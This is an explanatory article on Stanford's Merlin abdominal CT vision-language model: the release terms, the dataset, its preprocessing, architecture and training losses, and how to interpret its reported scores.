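# Stanford's Merlin CT model: what was released, how others have used it, and what clinical use still requires

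## What is Merlin, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Merlin is an artificial intelligence model for computed tomography (CT) scans of the abdomen. A research group at Stanford University built it, posted a preprint in 2024 and published the work in *Nature* on 4 March 2026. The model processes a whole three-dimensional scan at once and converts it into numbers. Software can use those numbers to estimate whether the scan shows a given abnormality, which diagnoses the hospital recorded for that visit, and which of a set of written reports belongs to the scan. With further training, Merlin can also estimate a patient's risk of some chronic diseases over the next five years, outline organs, or draft a radiology report. It is named after the legendary figure who could supposedly perceive everything in the present (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, *Merlin*).

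The group has released the model and a large dataset for other researchers, but Merlin is still a research model. The argument for building it starts with a problem in hospitals, where doctors order more scans than radiologists can comfortably get through.

### From scan to report

A CT scanner aims a narrow X-ray beam at the patient and spins it quickly around the body. A computer turns the signals into cross-sectional pictures, called slices, and can stack them into a three-dimensional image, according to *Computed Tomography* (2022) from the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB), a part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that helped pay for Merlin. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, compares the slices to those in a loaf of bread. An abdominal scan can contain more than 300 slices.

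A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, has to look through that stack. Much of the work comes from the number of structures to check: the liver, gallbladder, spleen, pancreas, kidneys, bowel, pelvic organs, blood vessels and lymph nodes, plus the bottom of the lungs and a long section of the spine. The abnormality that matters may be tiny and may be unrelated to the reason for the scan.

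The radiologist then writes a report that includes findings and an impression. In the findings, the radiologist records what they observed in each organ. In the impression, they highlight what is clinically most important. Suppose a scan shows a normal liver, two gallstones, a harmless kidney cyst and an inflamed appendix. All four belong in the findings, but the impression would lead with the appendix because the patient may need urgent surgery.

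The report goes back to the doctor who ordered the scan, and more tests often follow before a diagnosis is made. The hospital separately assigns standard diagnosis codes to the visit. So for every past scan, a large hospital already has an expert's detailed written description and a list of the patient's diagnoses. Stanford researchers trained Merlin on that material.

### The workload argument

Blankemeier and colleagues begin by saying that Americans undergo over 85 million CT scans a year, about a quarter of them abdominal, and that an abdominal scan often takes 20 minutes to interpret. NIH's summary for the public, *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026), says interpretation can take "as long as 20 minutes" and adds that the number of radiologists has not kept up with the number of scans. According to Yee's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*,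 a report for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the *Nature* version makes the same case with a worldwide figure of 300 million scans a year.

The scan count is, if anything, now too low. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues, 2025) puts the US total for 2023 at 93 million scans. About 30 million of those covered the abdomen and pelvis, which is closer to a third than a quarter.

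Twenty minutes is a somewhat high estimate. *Time Is Money*, a study of radiologists' reporting times, timed 57 abdominal CT reports and found a mean of 15.8 minutes with a standard deviation of 5.2. The times followed a bell curve, so roughly one scan in five would take longer than 20 minutes. The preprint's own source for the 20-minute figure is *Radiologist Productivity Analytics* (Udare, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), which analyzed 3,602 abdominal and pelvic CT reports by 33 radiologists. It found that specialist training did not explain the differences in speed between radiologists, and that years of experience were almost unrelated to speed. Reports for inpatients and emergency patients were faster than reports for outpatients.

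Still, thirty million scans at 16 minutes each come to about eight million hours of work a year. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* reports that 37,482 radiologists were enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023 (Medicare is the US public insurance scheme, mainly for older people). That would be a little over 200 hours each, or about five full working weeks, on abdominal CT alone. This is a very rough estimate of the scale, since it applies a mean from 57 scans to a whole country.

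Blankemeier and colleagues report that US radiology training posts rose only from 1,011 in 2006 to 1,113 in 2020, and that in May 2024 one job board listed more than 1,800 vacancies, compared with roughly 32,000 working radiologists. They also cite a projected shortage of over 19,000 radiologists by 2036, but that number probably isn't for radiology alone. It looks like the upper figure in *The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand* (2024), a forecast that the Association of American Medical Colleges commissioned. That figure, 19,500, covers a group of specialties that includes anesthesiology, emergency medicine, neurology, pathology and psychiatry as well as radiology. The low end of the forecast's range is a surplus of 4,300 doctors.

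Forecasts for radiology alone are much less severe. The American College of Radiology (ACR) cites a federal projection that the supply of radiologists will meet 90% of demand in 2038. Its research arm, the Neiman Health Policy Institute, expects the workforce to be about 21% larger in 2055 than today and the number of CT scans to grow by up to 25%. If these projections are right, the shortage will continue but not get much worse.

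Patients are nevertheless waiting longer for their scans to be read. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported a Neiman study of 2.9 million Medicare outpatient scans of all kinds. Between 2014 and 2024, the time from scan to interpretation rose by 177% overall and by 381%, or nearly fivefold, for CT. Almost all of the overall rise came after 2021. Radiologists did not become five times slower at reading scans, so scans must spend most of that time in a queue. A tool that saves minutes of reading time would help with the queue only indirectly.

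Besides workload, Blankemeier and colleagues give another reason for building Merlin. They argue that abdominal scans contain early signs of disease that routinely go unreported because the radiologist is answering a different question. A scan for kidney stones also shows the spine, for instance, and a model might detect thinning bone there years before a fracture.

Merlin is also meant to reduce the hand-labelling that AI for radiology usually requires. By May 2024 the FDA had cleared 882 devices that use machine learning, 671 of them for radiology, but developers usually train a new model from scratch for each task, on scans that experts have labelled by hand for that purpose. Expert time is expensive, and there are hundreds of possible tasks for the abdomen. A single model that could learn from the reports and diagnosis codes hospitals already produce would make most of that labelling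 unnecessary.

### What kind of model it is

A trained model consists largely of its *weights*, a very long list of numbers. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. Anyone with the weights can run the model.

Merlin is a *foundation model*, which means its makers trained it once on broad data so that they or others could use or adapt it for many tasks. Radiologists' reports and the hospital's diagnosis codes served as the training labels. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026), the press release that accompanied the *Nature* paper, describes such models as learning from "unlabeled" data, which is true of Merlin only in the sense that nobody labeled scans specifically for the project.

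It is also a *vision-language model*, meaning it learned from images together with text. One part turns a scan into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and another part does the same for text. Training moves each scan's embedding closer to that of its own report and further from those of other patients' reports. Software can then compare any scan with any sentence by measuring how close their embeddings are.

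This lets users apply the model *zero-shot*, that is, to a task for which it had no further training. To check a scan for ascites (fluid in the abdominal cavity), a user writes phrases such as "large volume ascites present" and "no ascites", and the software reports which kind of phrase matches the scan more closely. The user does not need to collect ascites cases first.

Other tasks do need examples. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on new data and changes some or all of the model's weights. The Stanford group did this to predict five-year disease risk, using past patients whose later diagnoses they could look up. A *linear probe* takes less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier, which multiplies each number in the embedding by some factor and adds up the results. Because such a simple classifier can do little by itself, researchers use linear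 probes to test how much useful information the embedding already holds.

A claim that Merlin can detect a condition may mean that a hospital could check for it today by typing in a phrase, or that the hospital would first have to assemble several hundred of its own cases and train a model on them.

### How to read the scores

Three measures come up again and again in work on Merlin.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen scan with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the sick patient scores higher in five of the six sick-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

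AUROC is easy to misread, and NIH has misstated Merlin's result on diagnosis codes. Its 4 March press release correctly described the result as picking the likelier of two scans over 81% of the time. Its 17 March public summary instead described it as predicting the correct diagnosis "with more than 81% accuracy", which is a much stronger claim. Doctors see one patient at a time, not a pair in which exactly one is known to be ill. AUROC also doesn't measure how many alarms would be false once someone sets a threshold.

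The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged scans that are real cases) and sensitivity (the share of real cases that the model catches), so it stays low if either one is low. Suppose 10 of 100 scans show gallstones, and a model flags 12 scans, 8 of them correctly. Precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and sensitivity is 8/10, or 0.80. F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73.

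F1 depends on how common the finding is in the test set, so a score means little without that figure. A useless model that flags every scan gets an F1 of 0.18 when one scan in ten has the finding and 0.67 when half do.

The Dice score measures how closely a model's outline matches a reference outline. If a model marks 90 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) as spleen, the reference marks 110, and 80 voxels are in both, the Dice score is 2 × 80 / (90 + 110) = 0.8. A perfect match scores 1, and no overlap scores 0.

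### Who made it, and what NIH hopes for

Akshay Chaudhari, a professor of radiology and biomedical data science at Stanford, led the project. The co-first authors are Louis Blankemeier, who did the work as a Stanford graduate student, and Ashwin Kumar, a graduate student there. Most of their roughly forty co-authors were at Stanford, and the others were at institutions including the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the University of California, Berkeley, and Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in Brazil.

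Three NIH institutes funded the research: NIBIB, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, and the National Institute of Arthritis and Musculoskeletal and Skin Diseases. NIH also lists the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (a separate federal agency), the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center and the Promedica Foundation as funders. According to the preprint, no funder had a role in the study's design, analysis or writing.

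According to NIH's release, the team hopes to win regulators' approval for Merlin "for simpler tasks", perhaps soon, by building on "prior precedent". The precedent is presumably the narrower radiology tools that regulators have already allowed onto the market. Harder tasks, such as writing reports, would come later, after the team has refined the model. This plan is more modest than the release's headline, that automated CT analysis "could fast-track clinical assessments", and Blankemeier's suggestion in the release that with Merlin one could potentially "jump straight from imaging to a possible diagnosis".

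The word "could" in that headline is accurate, because NIH was describing what a research model might lead to. It announced no clinical programme, and it named no hospital that would use Merlin on patients, no company that would sell it and no date for an application to the FDA.

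## What exactly was released, when, and on what terms?

NIH helped to fund Merlin and announced it, but Stanford released it, holds the files and sets the terms. NIH wrote in its summary of 17 March 2026 that the researchers had made their model, code and dataset available to others, but the terms for the model and the scans differ. Anyone can download the model without asking permission, and a company can build a product on it. To get the scans, a researcher has to accept an agreement with Stanford, and a company has to obtain a licence.

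The table lists the items as they stood after the *Nature* paper. It draws on the package page and model card that Blankemeier and colleagues maintain, and on *AIMI Shared Datasets*, which gives the general terms of Stanford's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI).

| Item | Where it is | What it contains | Who may use it, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | GitHub, in the account of Stanford's MIMI research group | Programs that run the model, demos, and instructions for getting the dataset | Anyone can download it; the project's own licence applies |
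| Installable package, `merlin-vlm` | PyPI, the main public library of Python software | The same code, in a form that installs with one command | As for the code |
| Main weights | Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | One file of 1.08 GB, plus a sample scan | Anyone, for any purpose, under the MIT licence |
| Weights for report writing and five-year disease risk | The same Hugging Face repository | Two more model files | Presumably the same MIT licence |
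| Segmentation code | A separate code repository, with one file on Hugging Face | Software that combines Merlin with nnU-Net, an open-source tool for outlining organs | Anyone can download it; nnU-Net has its own licence |
| Merlin Abdominal CT Dataset | Stanford AIMI | 25,494 scans with their radiology reports, plus labels | Researchers who accept the data-use agreement, for non-commercial work; commercial users need a separate licence |

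The package and the weights are separate downloads. Version 0.0.7 of the package is about 16 kilobytes, far too small to contain the model. A hospital that wants to run Merlin on a computer without internet access would therefore have to download the weights in advance.

Blankemeier and colleagues put the Hugging Face repository under the MIT licence well before the *Nature* paper. This permissive licence lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice, and it provides no warranty.

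### A release spread over about two years

Anyone who first heard of Merlin in March 2026 could easily think that everything came out that week. Most of it was already online.

The main weights file has a date in its name, which is 2 April 2024 if read month first. The preprint followed in June 2024. The code was initially in Louis Blankemeier's personal GitHub account, with a link to the weights on Hugging Face. There was no package yet, so users had to copy the whole repository. The demo took one scan and its report and returned an embedding of each, along with predictions of the patient's phenotype codes (disease categories that group related diagnosis codes).

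The exact upload date of the weights is harder to determine because Hugging Face shows a file's age instead of its date. A listing from before the *Nature* paper gave the file's age as "about 1 year", so the upload was around early 2025 at the latest and may well have been in 2024.

The package then grew one task at a time:

- In version 0.0.4, Blankemeier and colleagues offered embeddings and phenotype classification. They also announced the dataset.
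- In version 0.0.5, Blankemeier and colleagues added report generation.
- In version 0.0.6, Blankemeier and colleagues added five-year disease prediction.
- In version 0.0.7, they added a link to the segmentation repository.

The first three of these versions cite the 2024 preprint, and only 0.0.7 cites *Nature*, so report generation and disease prediction were probably available before the announcement too.

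Other groups were using the dataset by then. At the 2025 meeting of MICCAI, a large medical imaging conference, researchers at Johns Hopkins University presented a method for training tumour-detection software. The university's *Merlin Plus*, a set of computer-drawn organ outlines for all 25,494 scans, accompanies that work. In January 2026, two months before the *Nature* paper, *Organ-Aware Attention Improves CT Triage and Classification* reported experiments on the dataset using Stanford's division into training and test scans.

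An earlier version of the model card from Blankemeier and colleagues showed 54,963 downloads of the weights in a month, and a later version showed 11,324. A single laboratory that runs the same script on many machines can add a lot of downloads, so these counts are weak evidence of how many groups use Merlin, and the drop is weak evidence of falling interest.

What March 2026 added was mainly a peer-reviewed paper and a great deal of publicity.

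### What is in the dataset

The scans come from ordinary care at Stanford between December 2012 and October 2018. The group searched the hospital's research database for nine billing codes covering CT of the abdomen, the pelvis or both. This produced a fairly natural sample of the hospital's patients, whereas many older public datasets consist of cases chosen because they showed a particular tumour or organ.

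A CT examination usually produces several series of images, for example at different times after an injection of contrast dye. Blankemeier and colleagues kept only the series with the most slices from each examination, with an average of about 416 slices. They then used software to identify each series' contrast phase, and it classified 97% as portal venous, the phase roughly a minute after the injection when the liver and its veins show up well. Only 0.26%, or about 66 scans, had no contrast, so the dataset is of little use for studying non-contrast scans, which doctors usually use to look for kidney stones. It also can't be used to compare phases within an examination, which is how radiologists characterise many liver tumours.

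Each scan comes with its report. The findings sections average a little under 400 tokens (words or pieces of words).

An ethics board approved the study and waived informed consent because the records already existed. In support of such reuse, the preprint cites an ethical framework for sharing clinical images. Nigam Shah and Curtis Langlotz are among the co-authors of both the framework and Merlin. To protect patients, the Stanford group converted the scans to NIfTI, a research file format, and removed the identifying data that hospital image files carry. It also manually reviewed the 25,494 scans and their reports for personal health information. The reports' free text is harder to review because a radiologist can type a name or a date anywhere in it.

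The original release apparently also left out patient identifiers and scan dates, since *Merlin Plus* (September 2026) lists both among its additions, along with 1,153 tumour outlines. Without identifiers, a user could not tell which scans belonged to the same person. If a patient has scans in both the training and test sets, a model can score well partly by recognising the patient.

Stanford says it guarded against this, but the sentence in the preprint is garbled. It says that multiple scans from one patient "do not exist in a single split", which, taken literally, would cause the problem by scattering each patient's scans across the training, validation and test sets. This is almost certainly a slip, because the scan counts don't fit the literal reading. *Merlin Plus* reports 18,317 patients, of whom 3,830 have at least two scans and 1,524 have at least three. If nobody had more than three,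 the total would be 23,671 scans, not 25,494. Some patients must therefore have four or more, and four scans cannot go into three sets without two sharing a set. *Organ-Aware Attention Improves CT Triage and Classification* describes the released sets as patient-disjoint, meaning that no patient appears in more than one. Anyone can now check this with the new identifiers.

### Where the paper and the release disagree

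The downloadable dataset is slightly smaller than the one in the preprint. *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of the released sets.

| | Preprint | Release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scans | 15,331 | 15,314 | 17 |
| Validation scans | 5,060 | 5,055 | 5 |
| Test scans | 5,137 | 5,125 | 12 |
| All scans | 25,528 | 25,494 | 34 |
| Patients | 18,321 | 18,317 | 4 |

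The most likely explanation is that Stanford withheld 34 scans after its privacy review, though the preprint gives no reason. Myronenko and colleagues also report that 43 of the 5,125 test scans have no labels for the findings researchers usually test, which leaves 5,082.

Later papers give inconsistent figures. *GreenRFM* (2026) uses the preprint's, including the 5,137 test scans, while *ORCA* (2026) reports 15,309 training scans, five fewer than Myronenko and colleagues. Differences this small will hardly change an average score, but they are a nuisance for anyone trying to reproduce a result exactly. They also suggest that some authors copied their numbers from the preprint without counting the files.

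The disagreement about where the patients came from is more serious. Johns Hopkins University's dataset page says the scans came from the Stanford Hospital Emergency Department, and *Super-Generalist* (2026) repeats this. The preprint instead lists 37% inpatients, 35% emergency patients, 16% outpatients and 8% patients under observation. The preprint is the better source because it comes from the team that collected the data. The later *Merlin Plus* paper also doesn't describe the scans as coming from the emergency department, and gives their source only as the hospital's image archive.

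The emergency-department description of the dataset is misleading because more than 60% of the patients came from elsewhere in the hospital. Inpatients may have drains, recent surgery or advanced cancer, and outpatients often come for planned follow-up, so the mix of findings will differ from that of an emergency department.

### What is missing or unclear

The most important data apparently missing from the release are the diagnosis codes. Merlin was trained on about 1.8 million of them, according to the preprint. (NIH's press release says "nearly one million", and the *Nature* version may count them differently.) PYCAD, a medical imaging software company, has published the fullest outside list of what the download contains. The list includes the scans, the reports, the division into training and test sets, labels for the zero-shot findings, labels for five-year disease prediction, and some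 data on the patients and scanners, but not diagnosis codes. Johns Hopkins and the other papers describe only scans, reports and finding labels.

If the codes are absent, nobody outside Stanford can repeat the training exactly or recheck the headline result on 692 phenotype codes using the same patients. Their absence would matter less to someone who only wants to train a similar model. In the preprint's experiments, a version trained on the reports alone did nearly as well on zero-shot findings, with an F1 score of 0.730 against 0.741 for the full model.

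The five-year labels seem to be public, according to PYCAD's company blog. The blog is a second-hand source, so researchers who need the labels should confirm that they are available before planning a study around them.

The dataset does not include the 44,098 scans from three outside sites on which Blankemeier and colleagues tested Merlin. The preprint identifies these sites only as one out of state and two in state. Other researchers can test Merlin on their own hospitals' scans, but they cannot rerun those tests. They can repeat two smaller tests that used public datasets, VerSe (spine scans) and TotalSegmentator (scans with organ outlines).

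It is also unclear which report writer Stanford released. In the preprint, RadLlama-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, writes the report from Merlin's output. But the name of the report-writing file on Hugging Face begins with "resnet_gpt2", and GPT-2 is a much smaller and older language model, released by OpenAI in 2019. If the name is accurate, the downloadable report writer is not the one in the preprint, and the preprint's report-writing scores may not apply to it.

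There is a plausible legal reason for such a swap. RadLlama-7B is a version of Meta's Llama 2, which has its own licence, and its developers trained it further on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records that researchers can use only under an agreement. Stanford could not simply have released all of that under an MIT licence. This is a guess, which a sentence on the model card could confirm or rule out.

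### What a company may do with it

The difference between the two sets of terms matters most to companies. Stanford AIMI offers its datasets free for non-commercial research and requires a commercial licence for anything else. It now sends users to Redivis, a data-hosting platform, for downloads and asks them to credit the centre using set wording. As recently as August 2026, *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) similarly described Merlin's scans as available through AIMI to users who complete a data-use agreement.

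A company that wants to sell software for flagging enlarged spleens can download Merlin's weights, fine-tune them on scans from hospitals it works with, and sell the result without paying Stanford. It would have to buy a licence to fine-tune on Stanford's 25,494 scans. It would very likely also need one to test the product on those scans before sale, because that testing would not count as non-commercial research.

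Stanford controls both the weights and the scans used to train them, so it can make the weights free for commercial use without doing the same for the scans. Other groups must accept Stanford's conditions before they train a model on the dataset, and the wording of that agreement determines whether they can offer their own weights to companies. A company should therefore check the terms of any model that others have trained on these scans, even if the model's download page lists a permissive licence.

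Merlin's image half started from weights that earlier researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and its text half started from clinical Longformer, a language model for medical notes. A careful lawyer would also check the terms of both. The MIT licence covers only rights in the software, so a company would still need the FDA's permission to sell a medical device built on Merlin.

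### Is it the largest collection of abdominal CT data?

According to NIH's press release, the researchers say this is "the largest collection of abdominal CT data to date", but that claim is wrong as stated.

MedVL-CT69K, the dataset behind an earlier model called fVLM, contains 272,124 CT scans from 69,086 patients, all with reports. It has more than ten times as many scans as Merlin's dataset and nearly four times as many patients. *Super-Generalist* calls it an abdominal dataset, but Myronenko and colleagues say it also covers the chest and other regions. The number of abdominal scans is therefore probably lower, but Merlin's dataset would have more only if less than about a tenth of the scans were abdominal.

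The preprint itself contains a counterexample. One of the outside hospitals in Blankemeier and colleagues' tests of Merlin supplied 25,986 abdominal scans, a few hundred more than Stanford's own collection.

NIH's claim holds up much better if it refers to data that other researchers can obtain. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (2025), a review of 46 public collections, counted 50,256 studies in total and found that 59.1% of the cases were reused from one dataset to another. Merlin's 25,494 scans are about half that total. Most of the collections are small, with an average of about 1,100 studies each, and many exist to train software to outline organs or tumours, which doesn't require written reports. Merlin is probably the largest abdominal CT dataset with full radiology reports that outside researchers can obtain, and NIH could have safely made that more limited claim.

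## How does Merlin work, and what happens when someone runs it?

When someone runs Merlin on an abdominal CT scan, the software first converts the scan to a fixed size. An image encoder then reduces the scan to a list of 2,048 numbers, and smaller components turn those numbers into findings, diagnosis codes, organ outlines or text.

### Preparing the scan

The software reorients the scan so that its axes run from left to right, back to front and bottom to top. It then resamples the scan, estimating new values on a regular grid with points 1.5 mm apart within each slice and 3 mm apart between slices. In a typical scan, each slice has 512 by 512 points less than a millimetre apart, so resampling loses roughly half the detail in each direction within a slice.

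Each point holds a value in Hounsfield units (HU), which measure how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays. Water is 0 and air is −1000 by definition. Fat is around −100, most soft organs are somewhat above zero, and dense bone can reach 1,000 or more. Merlin's software clips values to the range −1000 to 1000 and rescales them to between 0 and 1, so water becomes 0.5. Clipping erases differences between metal implants and the densest bone, which rarely matters in the abdomen.

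Such a wide range makes soft tissues look alike. If a liver tumour is 40 HU darker than the liver around it, the difference on Merlin's scale is only 0.02. RADAR, another abdominal CT model, clips to between −300 and 400 HU, according to *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (2026), which makes the difference 0.057. *Multimodal Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts for 3D Medical Vision-Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model trained on Merlin's scans with a range of −175 to 250 HU, which makes it 0.094. A narrow range isn't necessarily better, because a network can learn to amplify small differences, and a narrow range removes most of the detail in the lungs and bones.

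Finally, the software pads or crops the scan around its centre to 224 by 224 by 160 points, which covers 336 by 336 by 480 mm at 1.5 mm and 3 mm per point. The result has about 8 million points, compared with around 109 million in an average original Stanford scan of 416 slices.

The crop discards anything outside the block. For a patient 42 cm across, it removes about 4 cm from each side. That is mostly fat and muscle if the patient lay in the middle of the scanner, but could include the edge of the liver or spleen if they lay off-centre. Long scans are a bigger worry. In a 65 cm scan of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, the crop removes 8.5 cm from each end, and the lower end may contain the bladder and prostate. Anyone who runs Merlin on large patients or long scans should check what is left after the crop.

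*Astra* (2026), which describes a report-writing model that can use Merlin's encoder, avoids this problem for chest scans by cutting away the air around the body and resizing the rest to fit. However, an organ's size in points then no longer corresponds to its size in millimetres, which matters for findings such as an enlarged spleen. *Astra* keeps the centre crop for abdominal scans.

If a scan is too short, the software fills the missing slices with zeros, the same value as air, so the amount of padding reveals how long the original scan was. While adapting Merlin to patients in Taiwan, Kartika, Ma and Cheng (2026) found that a model can use this information as a shortcut (*Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model…*).

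Merlin also takes only one series of images at a time. It can't compare contrast phases unless someone runs it on each phase and combines the results, and it has no access to the patient's earlier scans. Radiologists compare new scans with earlier ones, so their reports often describe findings as "stable" or "unchanged". Merlin was trained on those words even though its input couldn't show whether a finding had changed.

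### The image encoder

Merlin's image encoder is a ResNet152, a network with 152 layers. Most layers consist of filters, which are small grids of weights. A two-dimensional 3-by-3 filter slides over a picture. At each position, it multiplies the nine brightness values beneath it by its nine weights and adds up the results. Depending on the weights, the total is high where there is an edge, a bright spot or a certain texture. Later layers combine these simple patterns into more complicated ones. A ResNet also adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes such a deep network much easier to train.

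The filters came from the network trained on ImageNet's photographs. Blankemeier and colleagues "inflated" them by copying the weights along the third dimension, so a filter of 3 by 3 weights became 3 by 3 by 3. At first, the inflated filter responds to the same patterns as before, but across three neighbouring slices. Training then adjusts all 27 weights separately.

As the scan passes through the layers, the grid gets coarser and each cell holds more numbers. By the last layer, the grid is 7 by 7 by 10 cells, with 2,048 numbers in each. Dividing the original block by that grid gives a cube 48 mm on a side for each cell, although the cell's numbers also depend on the surrounding tissue. Averaging over the 490 cells, the usual last step in a ResNet, gives one list of 2,048 numbers for the whole scan. A 5 mm gallstone directly affects only one or two of those cells, so it may contribute little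 to the average.

Blankemeier and colleagues chose this network after comparing several on the prediction of diagnosis codes. ResNets reached an average AUROC of about 0.80, ahead of ConvNeXt (0.76 to 0.79), a newer type of filter network, and a Swin Transformer (0.74), which uses a different mechanism from filters. Their results hardly support their conclusion that larger models consistently did better. A 50-layer ResNet scored 0.798 and a 152-layer one 0.801, while the second-smallest ConvNeXt did worse than the smallest. The Swin Transformer had only 3 million parameters because of its heavy computing needs, so its last place is weak evidence of how a full-sized one would perform.

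### The text encoder

Merlin processes reports with Clinical Longformer, a language model the group chose because it accepts up to 4,096 tokens. In Stanford's reports, 21% of the findings sections are longer than 512 tokens, a common limit for older language models. OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP, two general vision-language models that the group used for comparison, accept only 77 and 256 tokens, respectively. They would cut off the end of many reports, where findings in the spine or pelvis often appear.

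Most language models compare every token with every other token, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Longformer makes fewer comparisons by comparing each token mainly with its neighbours.

Kartika and colleagues report about 122 million parameters in the image encoder and about 149 million in the text encoder. At four bytes each, the parameters take up 1.08 GB, which matches the size of the weights file that anyone can download.

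### Training on diagnosis codes

Stanford trained the image encoder on diagnosis codes and reports at the same time.

The hospital's records contained 16,553 different diagnosis codes. Many mean nearly the same thing to a radiologist, so the group used an existing scheme to merge them into 1,692 phenotype codes. These form a hierarchy, and a patient with a specific disease also counts as having the broader categories above it. Each scan therefore comes with a list of 1,692 ones and zeros.

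The model outputs a probability for every code, and training penalises each one with a formula called binary cross-entropy. If the patient has the code, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the model's probability and the logarithm is natural. If the patient doesn't have it, the penalty is −log(1 − *p*). Confident mistakes therefore get large penalties. For example, if a patient has gallstones on record, the penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1.

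These labels are easy to obtain but crude. A code describes the patient's visit, not the scan, and many coded conditions, such as high blood pressure, may have no visible sign in the abdomen. A zero may also mean only that nobody entered the code. Blankemeier and colleagues therefore call the codes "weak supervision".

### Training on reports

For the reports, the group used a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. In each training step, the model converts each scan and report in a batch into an embedding of 512 numbers, then calculates the cosine similarity between every scan and every report. This is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The loss is low when each scan and its own report are more similar to each other than to the other reports and scans in the batch.

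In the symmetric form that Kartika and colleagues give, for a batch of *N* pairs, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between scan *i* and report *j*, and τ is a number called the temperature.

In a hypothetical batch of three patients, Ana has gallstones, Ben has an enlarged spleen, and Cy has a slightly enlarged spleen and a kidney cyst. The temperature is 0.5, and the similarities are as follows.

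| | Ana's report | Ben's report | Cy's report | Share for the correct report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's scan | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 62% |
| Ben's scan | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 47% |
| Cy's scan | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 36% |

Ana's entry in the last column starts with her three similarities, each divided by 0.5 and exponentiated, which gives 4.95, 1.82 and 1.22. The correct report's share is 4.95 / 7.99, or 62%, and its penalty is −log 0.62, or 0.48. Ben's penalty is 0.75 and Cy's is 1.02. The same calculation down the columns, which matches each report to its scan, gives penalties of 0.44, 0.86 and 0.94. The loss is the average of all six penalties, about 0.75. Guessing, with equal shares for all three options, would give a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

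Cy's scan is closer to Ben's report than to Cy's own. The next adjustment to the weights will mostly push Cy's scan and Ben's report apart and pull Cy's scan and report together. To do that, the encoder has to detect whatever distinguishes Cy from Ben, such as the cyst.

The temperature determines how much training concentrates on close calls. At 0.07, Ana's share would be over 99.9%, so her scan would contribute almost nothing to further learning. Cy's share would fall to 19%.

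A weakness of this loss is that it treats every other patient's report as wrong, even if it fits the scan well, and Merlin's training does not correct for this. *ARC-CT* (2026), which describes a chest CT model, calls these scan-report pairs false negatives and modifies the training to reduce their effect.

### Why the reports are split by organ

Merlin's training alternates between batches of full findings sections and batches containing only the text about one organ or region, such as the pancreas, which is the same for every patient in the batch. It rotates through twelve regions. Simple text-matching rules find the relevant part of each report, and if they fail, training uses the full report instead.

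Blankemeier and colleagues trained on short passages for two reasons. First, a long report can be too easy to match with its scan. If only one patient in the batch has had a kidney removed, the model can match that report on this fact alone and learn nothing from the other 300 words. Second, users later query the model with short phrases such as "no ascites", which are more like short passages than full reports.

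False negatives do limited harm with split reports, even though Stanford's radiologists use a standard template for normal organs, which makes many passages identical. In a batch of 18 spleen passages, perhaps 14 will say only that the spleen is normal, and those 14 can't be matched to their individual scans. But identical sentences have identical embeddings, so the best the model can do is place all 14 scans equally close to "spleen: normal" and the other four further away, which is what a user who asks about the spleen would want.

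Merlin splits only the text. It still has a single embedding for the whole scan, which must be close to a sentence about the liver, a sentence about the spine and ten others at once. Later models split the image too. The training described in *Super-Generalist* uses Merlin's scans and also alternates between organs and whole reports, but software first outlines the organs, and each gets its own embedding. In *Jolia*, Khlaut, Corbière and colleagues (2026) trained a model that learns by itself which parts of the scan to use for each of 102 anatomical regions. It beat an otherwise identical model with only whole-scan matching by 1.7 AUROC points on average, a modest but fairly consistent gain.

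### What each ingredient contributes

Blankemeier and colleagues ran an ablation study, changing one part of the training at a time and measuring the effect. The table gives the average F1 score for zero-shot findings, the average AUROC for phenotype codes, and how often the model picks the right one of 64 findings sections for a scan.

| Version | Findings (F1) | Codes (AUROC) | Right report out of 64 |
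|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 0.741 | 0.812 | 70% |
| Without splitting the reports | 0.656 | 0.814 | 73% |
| Reports only, no diagnosis codes | 0.730 | n/a | 69% |
| Codes first, then reports | 0.735 | 0.807 | 56% |
| Random starting weights instead of photographs | 0.698 | 0.786 | 58% |

Splitting the reports helps most with identifying findings. Without it, F1 falls by 7.9 points according to the preprint's text, or 8.5 according to the averages in its table. Splitting slightly worsens performance at matching whole reports, presumably because half of the training then uses text unlike the text in the test.

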